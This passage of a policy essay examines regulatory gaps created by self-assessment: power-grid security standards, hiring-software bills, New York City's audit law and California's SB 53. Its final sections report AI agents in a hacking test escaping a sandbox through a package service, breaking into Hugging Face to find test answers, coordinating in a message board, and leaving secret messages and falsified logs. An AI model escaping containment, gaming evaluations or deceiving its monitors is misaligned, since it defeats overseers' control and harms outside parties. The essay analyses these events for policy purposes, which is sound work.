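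Companies were also to apply the standards using "reasonable business judgment". NERC's guidance linked this phrase to a rule in company law that courts defer to managers except in extreme cases. FERC ordered NERC to remove the phrase because an attack on one company's system can spread to the whole grid, and a manager who thinks only of the company's shareholders will not consider that risk.

Power companies disagreed about the phrase. Their main trade association said it let companies choose how to comply but not whether to. Some companies feared that without it they would have to pay for expensive controls that added no security. But an association of rural electric cooperatives agreed that the phrase would in effect let companies exempt themselves, and NERC also supported removing it. Insiders do not always agree to defend a gap in a standard, and those who object can help a regulator.

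FERC also told NERC to give companies more guidance on CIP-002 and to arrange for outsiders to review their lists. So it knew about the main weakness from the start, but it approved the standards because sending them back would have long delayed any mandatory rules.

*Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), a letter to the industry from NERC's chief security officer, reported the results of a survey covering the second half of 2008. Only 31% of the separate companies that responded had identified at least one critical asset, and 23% had identified a critical computer system. The overall figures did not alarm Assante, because most of the companies were small and owned nothing of great importance. He was more worried about owners of power plants, 29% of which reported a critical asset, and owners of transmission lines, fewer than 63% of which did.

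Assante offered an innocent explanation and accused no one of evasion. Engineers design the grid to survive the loss of its most important single component, so by their usual reasoning few components are critical. But an attacker could take control of many substations at once, or misuse equipment instead of just disabling it. He thought some companies had started by assuming nothing was critical and then added items. He suggested they start with everything on the list and justify each removal.

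Saving money was another possible motive, since each asset on the list brought costs. The survey can't separate the two explanations, because an honest engineer and a manager looking for savings could both have submitted an empty list. Self-assessment has a weakness even where everyone is honest, because the company decides how much protection to buy while other companies and their customers bear part of the risk.

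NERC issued guidance, reviewed the methods that companies had devised, and concluded that these methods generally did not identify all critical assets. In February 2011 it proposed replacing them with 17 fixed criteria. For example, power plants that could generate at least 1,500 megawatts and transmission facilities that operated at 500 kilovolts or more would count as critical. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011) compared the two approaches using NERC's industry surveys.

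| Facilities that count as critical | Companies' own methods | Fixed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Substations of 500 kilovolts or more | 270 | 437 |
| Share of substations of 300 kilovolts or more | 50% | 70% |
| Control centres | 425 | 553 |

The fixed criteria would have covered 62% more of the largest substations and 30% more control centres. The second column of figures is a forecast based on companies' answers, not a count of what they protected afterwards. The figures are for facilities, while Assante's percentages are for companies, so they do not show how far his 31% would have risen.

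The new criteria would have reduced some coverage. They included fewer generators below 300 megavolt-amperes, a measure of size, and fewer plants of some kinds would have had any protected computers. A plant could still count as critical without any of its computers doing so. Of the 507 plants that would count as critical and could restart without power from the grid, 273 would have had no computer system that the standards covered. At large power plants, a computer system would count only if it served several generators and an attack on it could cut off 1,500 megawatts within 15 minutes. A plant with three 600-megawatt generators on separate control systems would therefore be critical but have no critical computers.

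FERC warned that fixed thresholds could also tell attackers which facilities lacked mandatory protection. Companies had different objections. Hydro-Québec said that voltage and output did not show how much a facility mattered, and NV Energy thought the criteria would cover facilities where protection had little value. In *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012), FERC approved the criteria but replied that it was concerned the new version still protected too little. It gave NERC until the end of March 2013 to submit a fuller one.

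The fixed criteria in version 4 never took effect. Companies had about two years to prepare, but before then FERC approved a replacement in *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013), so they moved straight from version 3 to version 5. Version 5 sorted computer systems into high, medium and low impact instead of critical and not critical, which brought smaller facilities under at least some requirements.

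NERC drafted both the weak rule and its replacement with the industry's participation, so insider drafting alone cannot explain the difference. By 2011, FERC had ordered changes, the survey had shown how few companies had identified anything, and auditors had started to check compliance. Researchers had also discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked industrial control systems, in July 2010. Any of these could have changed the industry's position, and the comparison does not show which mattered most.

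The records do not show who first proposed letting companies use their own methods, or that an attacker ever benefited from the gap. But the gap left important facilities outside the rules for years after FERC noticed the problem. Regulators still find such gaps. FERC's *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards Revisions* (2025) gave NERC 18 months, until March 2027, to address gaps in how the standards handle risks from suppliers.

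### Standards that work

Court cases and regulators' orders naturally deal with standards that went wrong, but the boiler code also contains a sound one. The disputed paragraph specifies only the result, which is that the fuel must stop by the time the water reaches a certain level. It does not require a float, though M&M sold floats and had a senior seat on the subcommittee in charge of the text. Hydrolevel's probe could meet the requirement, so M&M needed a misleading interpretation of it.

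Even the majority that ruled against ASME thought most of its volunteers served without concern for their employers' interests. Justice Powell called the codes "a valuable public service". He said that without them people would have to learn about boiler safety from their own experience or pay for another government agency. Forty-six states adopted the code, which shows that officials trusted it, but not necessarily that it prevented explosions. Comparing accidents in those states with accidents in the other four would give better evidence of that.

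The boiler committee may have done well partly because some of its members would lose money if the code was bad. An insurer pays when a boiler explodes, so it has a reason to want strict rules, although Hardin, who helped M&M, worked for an insurer. Makers of competing devices can also object to wording that favours a rival, if they have seats on the committee. On the tobacco committee, almost every member benefited from low readings. A committee can also look for critics outside its membership. For example, the American agency that sets cryptography standards invites researchers to try to break proposed methods.

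## Hiring-software bills and the "controlling factor" clause

In January and February 2024, legislators in six American states introduced bills to regulate software that helps make decisions such as who gets a job. The Record reported in *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* that central parts of all six closely resembled a confidential model bill from Workday, which sells human resources software. The company had a lot at stake, since its share of American job applications was nearly one in four, according to its policy manager, Laufer (2024), in *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level*.

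The evidence about who supplied the wording varies by state. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut said he considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the draft, and key language in his bill matched the draft almost word for word. Clyde Shavers of Washington said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release for her bill, AB 2930, quoted Workday lobbyist Chandler Morse as "pleased to have contributed to its development". Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island. Workday's wording may have reached those states through other legislators, since Maroney ran a working group to align the states' AI bills.

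Matching text does not show who wrote a phrase first. Bauer-Kahan introduced a similar bill, AB 331, in 2023. *A view from DC*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats that bill as the common source of AB 2930 and two related bills. Workday may therefore have taken some of its draft from California before promoting it elsewhere.

### How an employer leaves the law

The bills regulated "automated decision tools". The definition varied slightly between states, but software counted as one only if somebody had "specifically developed and marketed" or "specifically modified" it to be "the controlling factor" in an important decision. California's version also covered software that made the decision itself.

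Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications. The software scores them all, and a recruiter opens the 50 with the highest scores, interviews ten people and hires one. Nobody reads the other 950 applications. The employer says that the recruiter made the decision and that the score was one of several things she considered. On that account, the score was not the controlling factor, so the software is not an automated decision tool, and the employer has no duty under the law to assess it for discrimination or to tell applicants about it.

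The words "developed and marketed" create a second way to avoid regulation. A vendor could advertise its product as an aid to recruiters, or an employer could rank applicants with a general-purpose chatbot. Either could then argue that nobody had built the software to control hiring, no matter how much its scores influenced decisions.

Outsiders would struggle to challenge the employer's account. The 950 applicants would not know that software had scored them, and the bills gave them no right to sue. Public officials could ask for the employer's impact assessment, a document that evaluates a tool's purpose, data and risk of discrimination, but an employer that believed the law did not cover it would not have written one. Power companies had similar discretion when they listed their own critical assets, though their regulator at least surveyed them.

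Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told The Record that the clause "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said the wording and the lack of audits would make an employer's claim of exemption much harder to challenge.

Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which "an informed human is in the loop" and accountable for the result. It called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and noted that California's bill put the attorney general and the Civil Rights Department in charge of compliance. Scherer objected that the company selling or using a tool would write its own assessment, while an auditor is at least in theory impartial.

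Workday was right that the law needs a boundary, since few people would want a full assessment of a program that sorts applications by date. Some in industry wanted more lenient wording than Workday's. A coalition of business associations complained that "controlling factor" needed clarifying or narrowing, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). The bill also put duties on both employers and developers such as Workday.

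The word "informed" is the weakness in Workday's reply, because the recruiter in the example knows something about only 50 applicants and nothing about the other 950. The clause's test is whether the software controls the decision, but the employer defines which decision that is.

Hiring discrimination would have stayed illegal whatever the clause said. Derek Mobley, who says that more than 100 employers using Workday's software rejected him, sued the company in 2023 under existing civil rights law. Workday calls the suit meritless. A federal court has let his claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026). Laufer's slides for state legislators, by contrast, list "Don't make consequential decisions" as a feature of developers. Three years after Mobley sued, the two sides were still exchanging evidence. In May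 2026 a judge ruled that Workday's lawyer-directed bias tests may stay confidential. Notices and assessments could have helped applicants learn sooner what happened to them.

### California replaces the clause

In a letter of April 3, 2024, worker, consumer and civil rights groups offered to support AB 2930 if Bauer-Kahan amended it (Consumer Reports, *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2024). They wanted to stop employers from avoiding the law by having a person "rubber stamp" the software's recommendations. Later that month Bauer-Kahan replaced "controlling factor" with "substantial factor" throughout the bill. According to the committee's analysis, "controlling" set too high a bar, but she did not want to cover algorithms too minor to change the outcome.

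By late June the bill defined a substantial factor as one "capable of altering the outcome", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). Under that definition, the law would apply in the example of the applicant ranked 600th, because her application would have been read if the software had scored her higher. The June text also dropped the words "specifically developed and marketed", which is probably what Consumer Reports meant when it welcomed the deletion of "a loophole" and moved to full support.

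A similar gap remained elsewhere in the bill. People could ask for an alternative to the software only if the employer based its decision solely on the software's output, so involving a recruiter in the decision would remove that right. In July, staff at the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) recommended extending the right to decisions in which software played a substantial role.

Workday had backed the bill in the spring. Fortune (2024) reported that the company did so after legislators removed citizens' right to sue. However, He (2024) wrote in *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again* that the bill "once again" had Workday's support, so that change may not have been decisive. By July 2 the Senate committee no longer listed Workday or Microsoft among the supporters.

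Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill* reported that Workday had moved from "endorse" to "support if amended". Morse blamed earlier changes to the bill, without naming the clause. The new definition is an obvious possible reason, but the spring amendments also added explanations for rejected applicants and a ban on using a tool until its owner had dealt with any discrimination risk. A company could object to those while accepting a wider definition. Workday did object to breadth on another occasion, when it told the California Privacy Protection Agency that several parties thought the agency's draft rules on automated decisions might exceed its legal powers.

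In August, legislators narrowed AB 2930 to employment decisions. CalMatters reports that the bill then failed. A late version of the bill, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2930 (Automated decision systems)*, covered systems whose scores or recommendations "assist or replace" human judgment and are a substantial factor in the decision.

### What the states passed instead

The "controlling factor" clause does not appear to have become law in any of the six states. He found in April 2024 that none of the five bills outside California had cleared a committee. Epstein Becker Green's 2026 list of existing AI employment laws covers California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois and New York City, but not Rhode Island, Washington or New York State.

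A different law in Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing. The dispute over scope continued in May, when the state's human rights department proposed regulations requiring notice whenever AI would "influence or facilitate" a decision. It withdrew the proposal in June. Connecticut's law, signed in May 2026, will require many employers to disclose their use of such software to applicants and workers from October 2027.

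Colorado had gone further than any of them with its law of May 2024, which required risk assessments, notices and reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions. Unions were not satisfied with it either. Kjersten Forseth of the state's AFL-CIO, a labour federation that opposed the bill, told Fortune that relying on companies to report on themselves gave them "an extra boot to push down on a worker or consumer".

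Colorado never enforced the law. In August 2025 legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law compelled speech, and the U.S. Department of Justice joined the case. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while the court considered it. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the risk management programmes and annual impact assessments and concentrates on notice and disclosure. The replacement was an open rollback, like the 2013 swaps bill, whereas Workday's clause would have kept the duties but applied them to fewer tools.

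At least 20 other states proposed bills similar to Colorado's in 2025, but many stalled after the technology industry opposed them, MLex reported. Virginia's governor vetoed one. According to Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback* (2025), Maroney and other sponsors were by then considering bills that only required disclosure. Brianna Titone, who co-sponsored Colorado's original law, doubted that disclosure would achieve much without liability: "I still get denied my job."

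In California, Bauer-Kahan's next bill, AB 1018, faced a dispute over cost. LAist reported that legislative staff thought it could cost public bodies hundreds of millions of dollars, while a state report had concluded that no state agency used high-risk automated systems, despite past evidence that some did. Government agencies, like employers, may be lenient when they judge whether their own systems are high-risk.

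A narrower bill, SB 947, would bar employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline workers, and would require human oversight and independent verification. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the systems it covers as ones that "assist or replace" human decisions. A human reviewer could take an employer outside the law under Workday's clause, but SB 947 would make the review itself a legal duty, so an employer who claims that a manager decided would have to show that the manager checked. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2026, and Governor Newsom, who had vetoed a broader version in 2025, had until September 30 to act on it.

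Unions still expect the model to return. The Communications Workers of America's April 2026 guide, *Model legislation on AI in the workplace*, lists "The 'Workday Bills'" under bad legislation.

### New York City's measured version

Nobody has had to comply with the "controlling factor" clause, so its effect on employers can't be measured. The closest evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses covered hiring software must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the software selects applicants from each group. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7 (35 divided by 50). The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

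The law covers software used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In its rules, the city's consumer and worker protection department narrowed this to cases where an employer relies solely on the software's output, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore covers software whose score gets 40% of the weight when an interview and experience get 30% each. It doesn't cover the same software if the employer changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35% and never uses the score to overrule other conclusions.

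The department finalized these rules after two rounds of public comment. The rules do not indicate whether employers or vendors asked for the narrower definition, so they are not evidence about insider drafting, but they illustrate how a scope test works when it depends on an employer's internal procedure.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted a report.

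Nobody knows how many of the 267 used covered software, so that 5% is not a compliance rate. The rate would be 10% if 140 of them did and 70% if only 20 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report breaks the law. They list seven possible reasons for a missing report. The employer may not use covered software, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software. It may still be looking for an auditor, be withholding a finished audit, have notified applicants by email, or have posted the documents where people can't easily find them.

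The scope definition directly explains only the third reason. An employer that withholds an audit it owes is breaking the law, however the scope is defined. It may have a financial motive, since a bad result could help people sue for discrimination, which might cost far more than the city's maximum fine of $547,500 a year. Employers withholding bad results may be why only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, a common warning level in American employment law.

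The team also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have used no such software, so the replies do not show that all 23 exploited the definition. Other evidence suggests more strongly that some firms did. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered, and some told applicants that they did not rely solely on software, which is not enough to escape the rules. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, so the law changed at least one employer's behaviour. The sample was mostly firms that hire Cornell graduates, and retailers or warehouses might behave differently.

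Enforcement was also weak, which a clearer definition would not have fixed. In a December 2025 audit, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but the city's hotline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring software. The department found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

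New York's experience weakens one part of the case against Workday's model. The model's critics wanted independent audits, which New York requires, but employers there still decide whether they need one. Auditing the software for bias doesn't catch an employer that has wrongly decided the law doesn't cover it. Someone has to look at how the employer handles applications to check its claim that a human makes the decisions.

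The city's department has agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It may need their cooperation, because Wright and colleagues found that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative.

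## California's frontier AI law

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, has been in force since January 2026, whereas nobody ever had to comply with Workday's clause. The law applies to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of violating a safety document that the law required it to follow. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's computers, and state officials said the law had not required a report.

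### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, first proposed a stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used about 10^26 computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write safety protocols and make sure it could shut the model down. Outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

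The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations that registered opposition to the bill. Mission Local reported that eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He thought it put strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

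Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their June 2025 report recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the report, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. None of them builds AI models, so SB 53 did not begin as a draft by people who build the systems it regulates.

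The law's main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Public Press counted five such developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new model. Every developer that reaches the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

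A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

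Legislators narrowed the bill considerably in August and September 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a September 11 hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists 13 ways they did so "to address opposition concerns". They dropped the independent audits that were due to start in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

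*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes another change, which affected whistleblowers. The final law protects only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors lost their protection, so an outside tester who reports a danger has none under SB 53.

Although other changes weakened the bill, a change to its definition of a catastrophe strengthened it. The July version set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, asked Wiener at a hearing where he got that number, and the final text lowered it to 50.

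### What counts as a critical safety incident

The reporting duty depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. The table compares the July 2025 text, as given in an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, with the text as amended on September 5. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| Event | July 2025 | September 2025 |
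|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights | Reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| A developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
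| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Reportable, except in an evaluation designed to elicit this | Same exception, and reportable only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The difference matters most for serious accidents that injure nobody. If a developer lost control of a model and it did $900 million of damage to other companies' property, the July text would have required the developer to report it. Because nobody was hurt and the damage was below $1 billion, the final text requires a report only if the model also deceived the developer. A developer also need not report the theft of a model's weights until somebody is injured. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the Public Press that a thief with full control of a model could remove its safeguards by training it further.

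This is hard to reconcile with the reason legislators gave for having reports. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), they wrote that reports should keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", but a risk is usually no longer emerging by the time someone has been injured.

Still, a harm test is easy to apply, because people can generally agree on whether someone was injured, whereas engineers may disagree about whether an odd laboratory result was dangerous. Business groups made a similar point about the whistleblower clause, asking for a clear standard because researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. A harm test also keeps the emergency office from receiving many trivial reports. But these reasons don't justify every change in the table. The theft of a model's weights is about as easy to identify as an injury, and such thefts should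 be rare.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

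Mission Local later reported that about 1,200 agents, copies of the models working by themselves, had found a message board where they could coordinate, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was clearly right about most of the definition, since nobody reported an injury, a theft of OpenAI's weights or damage anywhere near $1 billion. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but under the final text a loss of control is not enough without an injury. The case for a report would have been much stronger under the July text, because Hugging Face could have argued that the cost of investigating and repairing a breach was damage to its money or property.

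KQED gave a different reason, that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local also described the reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. Both overstate the exclusion. It appears only in the clause on deceptive models, so a developer would still have to report a death that its model caused during a test. Even there, it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking.

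The deception clause is therefore the one that might have applied. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident, which found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. If that was deception to get around OpenAI's monitoring, the evaluation exclusion probably would not cover it.

OpenAI would also have had to judge that the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase legislators added in September 2025. Hundreds of agents attacking a company without human direction look like a small version of the cyberattacks the law lists, but the agents were seeking test answers, and the known damage was modest. The developer makes this judgement before anyone else sees the facts, so the clause relies partly on self-assessment.

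Snow testified before the investigators' report came out, but his office did not sound more worried after its release. A spokesperson told Mission Local in September that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company had a cybersecurity problem.

The public would have learned little from a report anyway. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the emergency office will send legislators only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. OpenAI told the public more than the law would have required, so it did not use the gap to hide the July break-in.

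In September Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover that incident either, nor the unauthorized access that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon after OpenAI's earlier disclosure. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other incidents there have been. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

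### Who narrowed the definition

The Assembly staff's list is good evidence that legislators narrowed the definition to satisfy opponents, but it does not show which opponent asked for the change or who worded it. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, said the late changes came out of discussions with the Governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic gave technical assistance and that Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group. When the Public Press asked who had made individual edits, a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions."

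The opponents' published letters don't settle it. In September, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and another trade association complained about trade secrets, fines, the 15-day deadline and thresholds based on a developer's size. They did not object to the list of incidents, but legislators had already cut it by then. OpenAI's known request concerned a different clause. The company asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. The final bill has a limited version of this, letting the emergency office accept federal rules that are at least as strict.

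Anthropic was the only large developer to support the bill publicly. In its letter, it wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the technical mandates in SB 1047. A law that matches what the leading firms already do requires little change from them, but it makes it harder for them to scale back those practices later, which was Anthropic's stated reason for wanting it.

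The evidence that industry got the bill narrowed is strong for the bill as a whole but weaker for the incident definition. I found no evidence that anyone wrote the definition to exploit it.

That would take evidence such as an email showing that a company expected its models to escape and wanted to keep it quiet. The ordinary reasons for lobbying, such as wanting to file fewer reports and reduce the risk of leaks and fines, are enough to explain the change.

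Staff also disclosed the harm requirement, plainly warning legislators before the votes on September 12 and 13 that some incidents would be reportable only if they caused harm. By the usual test, the requirement is an open exemption, because legislators who disliked it could have voted against it. Only the phrase about "materially increased" risk works more like a loophole, because its reach depends on how a developer reads it.

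### New York's wording

New York's legislators had already passed a bill with a different trigger for reporting incidents. Under their Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a developer had to report any incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not anyone was hurt. The Public Press reported that this included a model acting without a user's request and a loss of human control. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified. The bill also gave developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, protected contractors who were whistleblowers, and let state officials read most of what companies had redacted. Fines could reach $30 million for repeat offences.

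California's legislators could have borrowed this trigger. But the Assembly analysis, which compared the two bills, told them that both defined critical incidents similarly.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares New York's act with California's law and the one Illinois has since passed. New York's act takes effect in January 2027, so it could not have applied to OpenAI's test.

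### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI also proposed that the law cover conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

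OpenAI's wording closely fits the Hugging Face break-in and does not require an injury, but it would miss other incidents. The day before OpenAI disclosed that break-in, it disclosed that another model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The wording would cover such an escape only if the model could also have reached someone else's confidential data. It also would not cover agents that falsify logs inside their own company. OpenAI may have just described its most recent accident. Legislators who use the wording should first test it against the other incidents they know of.

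The request might also help OpenAI commercially. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the extra costs could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, but that the protections might still be needed.

Defending the existing law, a spokesperson for Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's update process would not have helped here. From 2027, the state's technology department must advise legislators every year on three definitions, all of which concern the models and developers that the law covers. It does not have to advise them on the definition of a critical safety incident, and the power that the Attorney General lost did not cover that definition either.

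Newsom went further on September 18, when his *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) asked officials to consider widening the definition to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". It also asked about a "kill switch" for frontier models, an idea from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting November recommendations favoured more incident reporting. Changing the definition takes a new statute, which legislators had not passed by early December.

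Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. A developer can break SB 53 even if it reports incidents as required, for example by not following its own framework.

### A framework that OpenAI wrote for itself

SB 53 lists the topics a framework must address, such as how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and uses outside assessors. It does not set the thresholds itself. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may also redact trade secrets, and the Public Press reported that the state has no authority to review the redactions.

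OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models rated "high" risk for cybersecurity, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. In early February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first to which it gave that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

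OpenAI denied any violation. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability. It also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

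If the Midas Project is right about the wording, the rating alone required OpenAI to apply the safeguards. If OpenAI is right, the requirement depended on how autonomous the model was, which OpenAI measured itself with tests it regards as stopgaps. The company wrote the rule, decided what it meant and established the facts. Power companies that listed their own critical assets had less freedom, because they could not also rewrite the standard.

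Nathan Calvin of Encode said the text did not look ambiguous to him, though he is not neutral, since Encode sponsored SB 53. The Midas Project, which supported the bill, said OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release, and that point holds whichever reading is correct. A rule does not bind a company much if the company can wait to explain the rule's meaning until the day it might be breaking it. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but the Assembly's analysis mentions no such rule for frameworks.

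The gap was probably not deliberate. OpenAI had a framework of this kind before SB 53 passed, so it likely wrote the clause as company policy, not as law. But once the law applied, OpenAI relied on the ambiguity and released the model. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan did not report any harm from the missing safeguards.

A developer can also weaken its framework openly. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, which rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger points. SB 53 requires developers to explain such changes but does not prevent them.

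### Trust but verify

The case for this arrangement starts with how fast the technology is changing. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that regulating too early may lock in policies that don't work, while regulating too late may leave people exposed to serious risks. Because the companies hold much of the expertise, the argument goes, the state should trust them to design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and have government bodies check their claims. Each round of disclosure also gives legislators better evidence for the next law.

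This is the theoretical argument for delegation in a fast-changing field. A company can revise its framework within weeks, while a statute that prescribed the right safeguards for 2025 would have been out of date by the time of the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic adds in its letter that, without a legal duty, a company that published and tested less could gain on its rivals.

The argument needs both halves, and the 2025 amendments mostly removed the second, outside checks on companies. Legislators dropped the audits, left redactions unchecked and took whistleblower protection away from outside testers. The state still receives mostly what companies choose to write, including summaries, normally sent every three months, of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models.

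METR and Redwood Research could conduct the Hugging Face investigation because OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI limited their work to 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated or fixed its security failures. Their findings on the agents were valuable, but a state auditor would not have had to accept those terms.

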